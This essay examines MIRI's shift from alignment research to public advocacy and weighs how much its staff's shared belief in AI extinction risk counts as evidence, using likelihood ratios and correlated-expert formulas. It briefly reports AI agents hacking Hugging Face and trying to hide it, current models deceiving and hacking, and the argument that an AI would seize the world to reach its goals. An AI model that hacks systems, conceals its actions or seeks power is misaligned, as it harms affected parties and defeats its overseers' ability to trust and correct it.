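In February 2023, Yudkowsky gave an interview to Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. In March he wrote an article in TIME magazine calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the long computations that produce the most advanced models. According to MIRI, the article was TIME's most visited page for a week. MIRI's leaders were pleasantly surprised by the response to both the interview and the article.

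In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement along with hundreds of scientists and public figures. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. It didn't estimate how likely extinction was or propose any policies.

Meanwhile, MIRI had appointed Bourgon chief executive on a trial basis in February and permanently in June, and it announced the change in October. Soares thought wider awareness of AI had created new political possibilities and that Bourgon was better placed to use them. MIRI also hired Lisa Thiergart to manage research, and Gretta Duleba, a former Google engineering manager who had become a relationship counselor, to manage communications. In the same announcement, MIRI (2023) said technical research was no longer its top priority, "at least for the foreseeable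 future."

Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI in November. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking the guests for their P(doom), which MIRI would not have predicted at the start of the year. In a *Written statement* for the forum, Bourgon (2023) introduced MIRI as a research nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. MIRI was still funding such research, but the introduction did not indicate that it had just become a lower priority.

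### Less hope in research, more in governments

MIRI explained the change in its January 2024 strategy update. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time but had gained some hope that governments would act. Until recently, they had thought an international halt so hard to achieve that solving alignment seemed more likely to succeed, even though researchers had made little progress.

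In 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, were more capable than some people at MIRI had expected. This made it more plausible that developers could build a world-destroying AI with few or no further algorithmic advances. But the public and policymakers were also more willing to listen than MIRI had expected.

MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until scientists understood it far better and could keep it away from malicious or careless people. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build the "off switch" that would let them stop AI development later. It wrote that such efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

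The second reason deserves more scrutiny than the first. MIRI had spent years on alignment research and had seen its main project fail, but it had much less experience with governments. Its new hope came partly from what it called the moderate success of its communications. A senator asking for a P(doom) shows interest in the issue, but negotiating a treaty with China would take far more than that.

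In May 2024 MIRI followed the update with its plan for communicating an "unvarnished" message.

### Thiergart's dissent and the researchers

Thiergart, who had been MIRI's research manager for only a few months, put her objection in a footnote to the January update. She agreed that pushing on communications and policy could help in the short term, but she wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and direct their work toward regulation, for example by working out how a safety standard should measure whether a model is dangerous.

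She also disagreed about the audience. She thought the world lacked strong technical arguments aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies more than it lacked philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She expected to achieve more by persuading companies and building a consensus among researchers than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

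MIRI followed part of this advice. In *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, Harlan Stewart (2024), who had just joined the communications team, described a new group for technical research on AI governance. It consisted of Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and MIRI hoped to expand it to five to eight people by the end of the year. The group would design technical parts of regulation, which was close to what Thiergart had asked for.

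She had also suggested drawing on the work of the Agent Foundations team, but MIRI parted with that team in June. By late 2025, MIRI supported only a small amount of in-house alignment research. Its communications team had about seven full-time members, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and MIRI planned to hire more.

Thiergart's footnote shows that a senior employee could dispute MIRI's strategy in MIRI's own announcement. An employee who thought the danger itself was modest would have found it harder to say so there, because the entire strategy depended on the danger being great.

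### Did the pessimism come first?

Some of MIRI's leaders sounded little more hopeful before 2023, which suggests that the campaign did not produce the pessimism. Soares reportedly put the chance of adequate safeguards at 5% in 2014, when he was helping to do the research himself.

In a 2014 reply to a Financial Times story, MIRI said AI safety was a harder challenge than managing climate change and would need several decades of careful preparation. It argued that taking over the world would help an AI achieve almost any goal, an argument still central to its case. It counted the equivalent of about five people worldwide working full time on the technical side of making a self-improving AI safe.

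MIRI's beliefs about timing did change. In its 2014 reply, MIRI said smarter-than-human AI probably wasn't coming soon, and that it wanted more research because the problem was hard, not because AGI was likely in the next decade or two. Its leaders had shortened their timelines by 2017, when they were still starting a research program and had no public campaign to defend.

Soares's estimate wasn't fixed either. He was more hopeful for a while after 2014, but by December 2020 he had declared MIRI's main research effort largely a failure, and MIRI began to cut back its alignment research around then. It didn't turn to communications and governance until 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares published their bleakest writing in between, when MIRI had no main program, so the new strategy can't have caused the beliefs they expressed there.

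But pessimism alone doesn't explain the turn to advocacy, since a similar degree of pessimism accompanied the opposite strategy in 2014. Suppose Soares once thought research had a 4% chance of preventing catastrophe and governments a 1% chance, then later swapped the two figures. His overall estimate of humanity's chances would barely change, but he would have good reason to stop doing research and start talking to senators. Such a shift fits MIRI's own account, in which its leaders became slightly more hopeful overall in 2023.

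In the comments on the January update, a person who referred to MIRI as "we" said they would be much less keen on government intervention if they thought people could solve alignment in time. By naming a belief that would change the strategy if it proved wrong, this person gave more support for the claim that the strategy followed from the belief than they would have by simply saying so afterward. MIRI's record before 2023 also suggests that its leaders formed their beliefs first and then chose the strategy.

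### Hiring people to deliver a message

The strategy could still have influenced beliefs after 2023, most obviously through hiring. A mathematician might join MIRI because the problems are interesting. Edward Kmett joined although his goals only partly matched the institute's. But a person whose job is to warn the public about extinction must either believe the warning or spend all day saying something they think is false. Most people would avoid a job that required them to do that, so a campaign will tend to attract believers even if no one asks applicants about their views.

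Repeated surveys of MIRI's staff would show whether its writers arrive more worried than its researchers or become so on the job. The fall 2023 poll can't show this because it came before most of this hiring.

Hiring also makes MIRI's collective statements harder to interpret. *The Problem*, last revised in December 2025, gives "the current view of MIRI's research scientists" that smarter-than-human AI built this decade will lead to an unprecedented catastrophe. MIRI doesn't say how many scientists this includes or how sure each of them is. The Agent Foundations team had left before the revision.

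MIRI cites the one-sentence statement that the heads of AI companies signed in 2023 right after giving its scientists' view. The statement is good evidence that many experts take the risk of extinction seriously, but readers can easily read more into it. *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), a news item based on a report in The Times, quoted Soares as putting the risk at "at least 95%" if current trends continue. It then said that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three AI companies shared his view, on the grounds that they had signed the statement, which gives no probability.

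### The book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. Its endorsers ranged from Bengio and the economist Ben Bernanke to Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. Producing and promoting it cost far more than it earned, but MIRI had wanted it to raise an alarm and hadn't counted on a profit.

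Clara Collier, reviewing it for Asterisk, found it more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but less coherent. Her most serious complaint was that they were "persistently unable to update their priors." MIRI's conclusions had stayed the same since 2008, when Yudkowsky imagined AI systems that programmers wrote by hand. Modern systems instead learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which Collier thought might give them some human values.

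In a discussion with potential donors, a MIRI employee answered this criticism by saying that Yudkowsky's case had never depended on how people built AI, because any system powerful enough to transform the world would be very hard to aim at human welfare. The employee compared this to playing against a strong chess program, which everybody knows will win even though nobody can predict its moves. If anything, the new methods made the employee more worried, since Yudkowsky had thought alignment would be hard even for a machine whose makers understood every part.

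This answer is partly fair. If an argument really applies to every kind of powerful AI, a change in technology shouldn't do much to weaken it. But the employee also thought that deception and hacking by current models had borne out MIRI's predictions. If bad behavior by today's models is evidence for the theory, good behavior must be at least weak evidence against it. Another critic made the related point that saying AI will kill everybody is much more specific than saying it will be hard to make safe. For example, an AI might win a conflict with humanity and then make a deal.

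The most hostile critic in the discussion told the employee that they would probably be fired for agreeing. The critic gave no evidence for this and later withdrew some unrelated recollections about Yudkowsky as unreliable. But even without an explicit threat, people can see that it is awkward to disagree at work with a bestselling book by both leaders.

### Money and feedback

A campaign also has to pay for itself. MIRI's spending fell after its research program failed, then rose again as the campaign grew.

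| Year | Spending | What MIRI was mainly doing |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Secret research, with its largest team so far |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Looking for a new plan |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | Hiring for communications and governance |
| 2025 | $7.1 million (expected) | Publishing and promoting the book |
| 2026 | About $8 million (budgeted) | Expanding the campaign |

The 2026 budget allocated $3.2 million to outreach, $2.3 million to research (mostly on governance), and the rest to operations.

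Money seems unlikely to have been MIRI's reason for turning to advocacy, since the change made its funding less certain. It had been operating on large donations from 2020 and 2021, when it was still a research institute. At the end of 2024, MIRI said it didn't know how many of the donors who had funded alignment research would also fund a campaign. It thought fundraising might become easier, because the new case was simpler and less technical, but might also become harder and force drastic cuts.

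MIRI initially drew down its reserves, which it projected at $16 million at the end of 2024 and $10 million a year later. Given its expected spending, those figures implied only about $1 million in income from donations and investments in 2025. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years and asked for $6 million, including $1.6 million that a grantmaker would give only if other donors matched it.

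The pressure on belief would therefore come later, once MIRI had donors who gave because they wanted someone to warn the public. A leader who then became much less worried would have to explain the change to those donors and to staff who had taken jobs for the same reason. One sign of this pressure would be if MIRI's leaders publicized bad news about alignment quickly but took months to discuss good news.

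Advocacy also gives an organization less feedback about whether it is right. When MIRI's secret research produced nothing useful, its leaders could see that something was wrong. Campaigners can find out whether people are listening, but people may listen closely to a mistaken warning. Even the campaign's progress was hard to judge from outside. One reader of the 2024 year-end post complained that it gave barely any details of what MIRI had done that year. A member of the communications team agreed that it was light on details, and said much of the year had gone into "revving up."

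One commenter on the January 2024 update had worried that if researchers appeared to make progress on alignment, MIRI could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. This could happen even if the progress wasn't real, because most people can't tell the difference. Another commenter thought MIRI should say what it believed anyway, and that if it turned out to be wrong, people should trust it less on other subjects too. This is a good rule for the public, but it also gives MIRI's leaders a strong incentive not to recognize progress on alignment.

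### What Soares was saying in 2026

Soares kept campaigning through 2026. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, he urged people to heed the warning signs and act immediately (Soares, 2026). The news outlet Zeteo published the essay and paired it with one by Paris Marx, a technology critic who was skeptical that AI would end humanity.

In October he gave a long interview on the podcast of Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions Over Fears AI Could Wipe Out* (2026), he wanted governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and encourage narrower uses, such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars. He also told Thompson that he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centers if those centers had a real chance of producing a superintelligence. Gioino reported that he compared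 such strikes to American strikes on uranium enrichment sites in Iran.

In this interview, Soares put the chance of extinction within a decade at better than even. His 2025 figure in The Times was higher, "at least 95%", and a critical review of the book in Arc attributed "above 95 percent" to him. The Times figure assumed that the world stayed on its current path and set no deadline, so he could have given both answers without changing his mind. For example, if he thought there was a 60% chance that companies would build superintelligence within ten years and a 95% chance that it would then kill everyone, he would put the chance of extinction in that period at 57%.

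The "at least 95%" is also very close to his reported 2014 estimate of a 5% chance of adequate safeguards, which implies a 95% chance of not having them. He made the 2014 estimate as a researcher at a small and obscure institute, which is good evidence that he didn't adopt his pessimism for the campaign, but it doesn't show whether he could still give it up.

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and many tried to hide what they had done. Soares told Thompson that this gave him hope, because it had demonstrated parts of his argument to the public without causing any known lasting harm. He was now hopeful about people's reactions to AI, which MIRI had also described in 2024 as the source of its new hope. An alignment result that made him more hopeful about the AI itself would be a much better test of whether he can still change his mind.

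## Whether MIRI's agreement is evidence about AI risk

If one MIRI researcher says that AI will probably kill everyone, an outsider has some reason to worry. If nine more agree, the outsider has more reason, but possibly not much more, depending on whether those nine would have agreed even if the first was wrong.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a researcher would predict catastrophe 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. The ratio is 3, so hearing the prediction should triple the outsider's odds that the danger is real. Someone who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would move to 3 to 9, or 25%.

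Now suppose five researchers make the same prediction.

| Why the five agree | Combined ratio | Outsider's new estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Each worked it out independently | 3⁵ = 243 | 96% |
| All five repeat one source | 3 | 25% |
| Their employer hires mostly people who agree | (95/90)⁵ ≈ 1.3 | 13% |

In the last row, 95% of the employer's researchers would agree with the claim if it were true, and 90% would agree if it were false. About twenty of them would have to agree to provide as much evidence as agreement from one independent researcher.

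MIRI's researchers probably don't fit any row exactly. Many learned the argument from the same essays, and many came through a hiring process that favored people already worried about AI. But some tested parts of the argument in their own research.

### Counting opinions that overlap

Statisticians have a formula for opinions that are neither independent nor identical. If n people make errors with a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho), their average is about as reliable as the average of this many independent people:

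n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When ρ, the correlation between people's errors, is 0, one person's error doesn't help us predict anyone else's, and when it is 1, everyone makes the same errors. Averaging n independent estimates divides their variance, a measure of typical error, by n. Averaging can't remove errors that people share, so when errors are correlated, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent.

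If the correlation ρ between any two people's errors is 0.8, five people count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent people, and ten count as 1.22. The total can't exceed 1/ρ, or 1.25, however large the group, a limit that *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives for similar experts. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) also showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. One outsider whose errors were independent of the group's would therefore add far more evidence than a hundred new colleagues would.

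Researchers have measured this overlap in AI models that grade or label text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish and finds that nine models from seven families count as about two independent votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another from a family already on the panel. The panel still did better than any single judge, so overlapping opinions can be worth collecting.

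These researchers could calculate ρ because they knew when the judges were wrong. Nobody can check predictions of human extinction this way, so 0.8 is only an illustration. MIRI could estimate ρ for shorter forecasts, such as what AI will be able to do next year, by checking whether its staff tend to err in the same direction. The formula also assumes that every pair of people is about equally correlated. That seems unlikely at MIRI, where Benson-Tilsen expected AGI decades later than most of his colleagues did.

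People who start with separate evidence can also come to agree. Suppose each person in a line has a private clue about AI that is right two-thirds of the time. They announce "doom" or "no doom" in turn, after hearing everyone ahead of them. The first two clues point to doom, and both people say so. The third person's clue points to no doom, but two clues outweigh one, so the third person says "doom" too. Everyone afterward does the same, whatever their own clue.

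Raymond Arnold worried that an information cascade might lie behind the short AI timelines of people around him. Suppose a hundred people say in turn whether AI is dangerous, and each has heard the earlier answers and seen a private clue that is wrong one time in three. If there is no real danger, the first two clues will both mislead one time in nine, and all hundred people could then agree on a falsehood although most of them had evidence against it. This can happen even if everyone reasons well, because a one-word answer doesn't reveal the speaker's clue. The later clues would still count if people announced exact probabilities, as in Aumann's theorem, or wrote down their independent impressions before listening to others.

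### Does a follower's agreement add anything?

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence beyond his own belief. The same is true of a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, as long as it is 80% whether or not the guru is right.

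Goldman described two ways a second person's agreement with a guru can add evidence. The person can reach the same conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or can listen to the guru's reasons, think of objections he never considered, and agree only after answering them. In both cases, the person might have noticed if the guru were wrong.

David Coady objected in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle isn't true in general, because followers who never check an expert's reasoning may still be good at recognizing experts. Alves and Posselt retell his example of a weather forecaster in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. If sensible people trust the forecaster because they know how past forecasts turned out, their trust is a reason to expect the predicted weather, even though they couldn't have predicted it themselves.

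Suppose an outsider thinks Yudkowsky is equally likely to be a good forecaster, who is right 90% of the time, or no better than a coin flip. His warning then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.3. If a good judge of forecasters vouches for him, even without checking his claims about AI, and this raises the chance that he is a good forecaster to 90%, the ratio rises to 0.86/0.14, or 6.1.

This skill, which Coady called meta-expertise, could make some deference at MIRI informative. Buck Shlegeris joined partly because Soares had impressed him on computer science and physics, subjects in which he could recognize a good answer. But someone's skill at physics is an imperfect guide to their judgment about superintelligence. A second recruit who is impressed for the same reason also adds less evidence than the first.

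In a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, Andrew Alexandra (2014) found the point about meta-expertise persuasive but rejected Coady's related claim that a rumor usually becomes more credible as it spreads, because people drop the implausible ones. Alexandra answered that people who share false beliefs will find false rumors plausible. Workplace rumors do tend to be accurate, and he suggested this is because coworkers care whether the rumors are true, know which colleagues are unreliable, and often include someone with relevant information. MIRI's staff cared a great deal and knew one another well, but nobody had seen a superintelligence, so no colleague could correct the others from experience.

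Jennifer Lackey replied to views like Goldman's that a follower's agreement can add support if the follower thinks critically. Zach Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains her reply with a logic exam on which Chad copies Beth's answer. Lackey argued that Chad's agreement adds support if he double-checks the answer, or at least considers whether Beth is good at logic, but not if he simply parrots her.

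Barnett agreed that checking can matter but proposed asking instead whether an observer could have predicted the agreement. If Chad always double-checks but never changes an answer he copied from Beth, his checking gives us no evidence that the answer is right. If he never rejects a correct answer and catches half of Beth's mistakes, he is twice as likely to agree when she is right as when she is wrong, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2.

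Under Barnett's test, people who have never met can also count as a single source of evidence if they use the same method. He imagined millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by the way it walks, a method that is right 90% of the time. If nobody misapplies it, all their verdicts together are worth exactly as much as one person's as evidence. But agreement alone doesn't show that people share a method. Two people who are each right five times out of six will agree at least two-thirds of the time because both are usually right.

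### Readers who became researchers

Suppose someone learned the case for AI risk from the Sequences and then spent five years doing research at MIRI. Goldman and Lackey would both say that this person's agreement adds evidence if the research could have exposed a mistake. For example, a mathematician who tried to design an AI that accepts correction might have found it easy, which would have weakened MIRI's case. The same work was much less likely to reveal whether AI systems trained on human writing pick up human values.

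Suppose that five researchers would each catch half of the mistakes in an argument. Their agreement would have a combined likelihood ratio of 32 if they caught mistakes independently, but only 2 if they all missed the same ones. The philosopher Jack Wright argues that independence is valuable because experts who think for themselves, or who have different perspectives, bring a wider variety of criticism and are less likely to agree on something false. A researcher who came to AI through neuroscience might therefore make MIRI's agreement stronger evidence than another careful reader of Yudkowsky would.

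Hiring makes the researchers' agreement easier to predict, and therefore less informative by Barnett's test. An outsider judging what careful readers think of MIRI's argument also has to count the readers who rejected it and went elsewhere.

Suppose a sound argument convinces 60% of careful readers and a flawed one convinces 30%. Five careful readers study an argument independently, and all are convinced and join MIRI. For an outsider who knows only about these five, the likelihood ratio is (0.6/0.3)⁵, or 32 to 1 in favor of the argument being sound. The outsider then learns that ten other careful readers weren't convinced. Each of them multiplies the ratio by 0.4/0.7, so the combined ratio for all fifteen is about 0.12, or roughly 8 to 1 against.

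Nobody has a list of these readers, and their opinions can change. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky would have been one of the ten. He later took AI risk seriously and wrote about why he had initially dismissed it. A critic who changes his mind after years outside an organization is better evidence for its case than a recruit who already agreed when he joined.

### The founder's forecasting record

If many people's views came from Yudkowsky, the value of their agreement depends heavily on how reliable he is. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel warned people against deferring too much to Yudkowsky. He called Yudkowsky's record of forecasting technological risks "at best fairly mixed." Yudkowsky had once predicted near-term extinction from nanotechnology, and had also predicted that his team would be able to develop AGI before 2010.

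A forecaster's warning is weaker evidence if he often predicts disaster. If Yudkowsky would warn of catastrophe 90% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it wasn't, his warning would multiply the odds that the danger was real by 1.5. If five people merely repeated his warning, the combined effect would still be 1.5.

After a long discussion of his post *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel listed its weaknesses in a comment. He said that he had used the first examples that came to mind, which he had labeled as cherry-picked, and that he had done little to weigh them against the fact that Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject longer than anyone else. He also said he might drop the example about Yudkowsky's use of a theoretical argument.

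But Garfinkel stood by the nanotechnology case, which a critic had compared to a dumb high school essay. He pointed out that very few people in their late teens and early twenties decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then start an organization to prevent it. He also found that prediction strikingly similar to the one Yudkowsky was making in 2022.

One commenter thought Garfinkel's conclusion was much too strong. They wrote that in a new field, "a mixed track record is the price of entry," and that people with cleaner records had mostly never made a big claim. They agreed there was a good case that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that he had been exceptionally good at finding those. Effective altruists had moved strongly toward his views over the previous decade, which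 the commenter found more compelling than anything in the post.

Garfinkel replied that being original is different from giving accurate probabilities. The community had already decided to take AI risk seriously, so what mattered now was whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%. He also doubted that the first person to develop a theory is always the best judge of its truth, since they may be attached to it or may have believed it before there was enough evidence.

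Both of them could be right. Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to study his arguments, but not to adopt his estimate of the risk. The shift among effective altruists toward his views is also weaker evidence if many of them changed their minds because they trusted him. Garfinkel thought the reaction to "Death with Dignity" showed the power of deference, since the post had a large effect without containing significant new arguments. But people might have reacted strongly because it is news when the founder of an AI safety institute says that humanity will probably lose.

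The commenter also warned that judging people by their track records could make deference worse. Someone who publishes an independent impression will sometimes be badly wrong, while someone who blends in everyone else's opinions will usually look sensible. If people then defer to the one who looks sensible, they are indirectly deferring to that person's sources, and the original thinkers lose influence.

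AI has advanced very quickly since 2022, which makes Yudkowsky's concern about powerful AI look more prescient. But this progress doesn't test his prediction that powerful AI would kill everyone.

### Which arguments people write down

An outsider who can't tell how independently people at MIRI and neighboring organizations reached their views can set aside their agreement and judge their arguments directly. This is MIRI's best defense, because its case is public and a sound argument remains sound even if everyone who repeats it learned it from one man. Christiano and the eight researchers at DeepMind examined that case point by point and accepted many of its premises but not all of its conclusions.

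Few outsiders have the time or knowledge to do this well, and selection also affects which arguments are available to them. Someone who finds the case for AI risk compelling may work on it for twenty years, while someone who finds it silly may read about it for an afternoon and return to other work. The worried side will then have longer essays and more answers to objections even if it is wrong, just as a professional astrologer could probably answer more objections to astrology than most astronomers would think to raise.

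When one side of a debate has better-developed arguments, its winning is weaker evidence that it is right, but the imbalance doesn't show which side is mistaken. Biologists, for example, have better-developed arguments than creationists, and the biologists are right. A fairer contest would involve paying capable skeptics to spend several years building the best case against MIRI and answering its replies.

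The skeptics are a selected group too, since people who expect AI to kill everyone are less likely to take jobs building it. Those who take these jobs may also own shares in the company. Goldman advised laypeople to give less weight to experts with an interest in the answer, such as those regularly paid to testify for the same side. MIRI's employees also have an interest, since many of their jobs depend on the danger being real.

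After these discounts, testimony from the two sides can cancel out. Suppose five engineers say that AI will be safe, and 95% of their colleagues would say so if it were true and 90% if it were false. Their combined likelihood ratio of 1.3 in favor of safety exactly offsets that of the five selected worriers in the table. After hearing all ten experts, the outsider is back at the original 10%.

### How independent are the outside experts?

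Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's alarm about AI is stronger evidence for MIRI's case than another MIRI employee's agreement would be. They spent decades outside the rationalist community developing neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. Both became publicly alarmed late in their careers, although this reflected badly on their own life's work. Their worry is therefore harder to explain by selection than that of MIRI employees, who may have joined because they were already worried.

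Hinton and Bengio are not completely independent of MIRI. By 2023, arguments about uncontrollable superintelligence had circulated for well over a decade, and both men could easily have encountered them. But Goldman's test allows people to learn an argument from someone else and then check it. Hinton and Bengio knew far more about neural networks than Yudkowsky did when he first made his case, so they could have spotted mistakes that readers of the Sequences would miss.

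An outsider should also count the pioneers who did not become worried. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio, has publicly dismissed the danger of extinction. The three have similar knowledge of neural networks, so their disagreement suggests that this knowledge isn't enough to settle how serious the danger is.

The worried outsiders also support a weaker claim than MIRI's. Hinton's public estimates of the risk are alarming, but much lower than MIRI's. Suppose ten MIRI researchers put the chance of extinction at 95%, and two outsiders put it at 50% and 10%. A simple average of all twelve answers is 84%. If the ten count as only 1.2 people, the average falls to about 54%. An outsider who discounted MIRI's agreement this way would still be very worried, but much less certain of extinction.

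The same formula applies to large surveys of experts, so a thousand respondents with a ρ of 0.3 count as only 3.3 independent people. AI researchers who have never thought about extinction, for example, may share a mistaken assumption that the future will resemble the past.

Some apparently separate experts also have ties to MIRI's circle. The speaker in *Will AI end everything?*, a talk, recalled spending their first day in America with Anna Salamon in 2008. Salamon explained AI risk and thought the speaker should drop what they were doing to work on it. The speaker wasn't convinced but promised to think about it, and gave the talk as an update on their thinking. Although the speaker didn't accept Salamon's view blindly, their answer in a survey would look the same as one from somebody who had never met her.

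A survey could distinguish these people by asking where they first heard the argument, what they thought of it then, and what has changed their minds since. It should also include people who considered the argument and lost interest. High estimates of AI risk from people who have few ties to MIRI and reached them for different reasons would be much stronger evidence for MIRI's view than the agreement of another ten employees.
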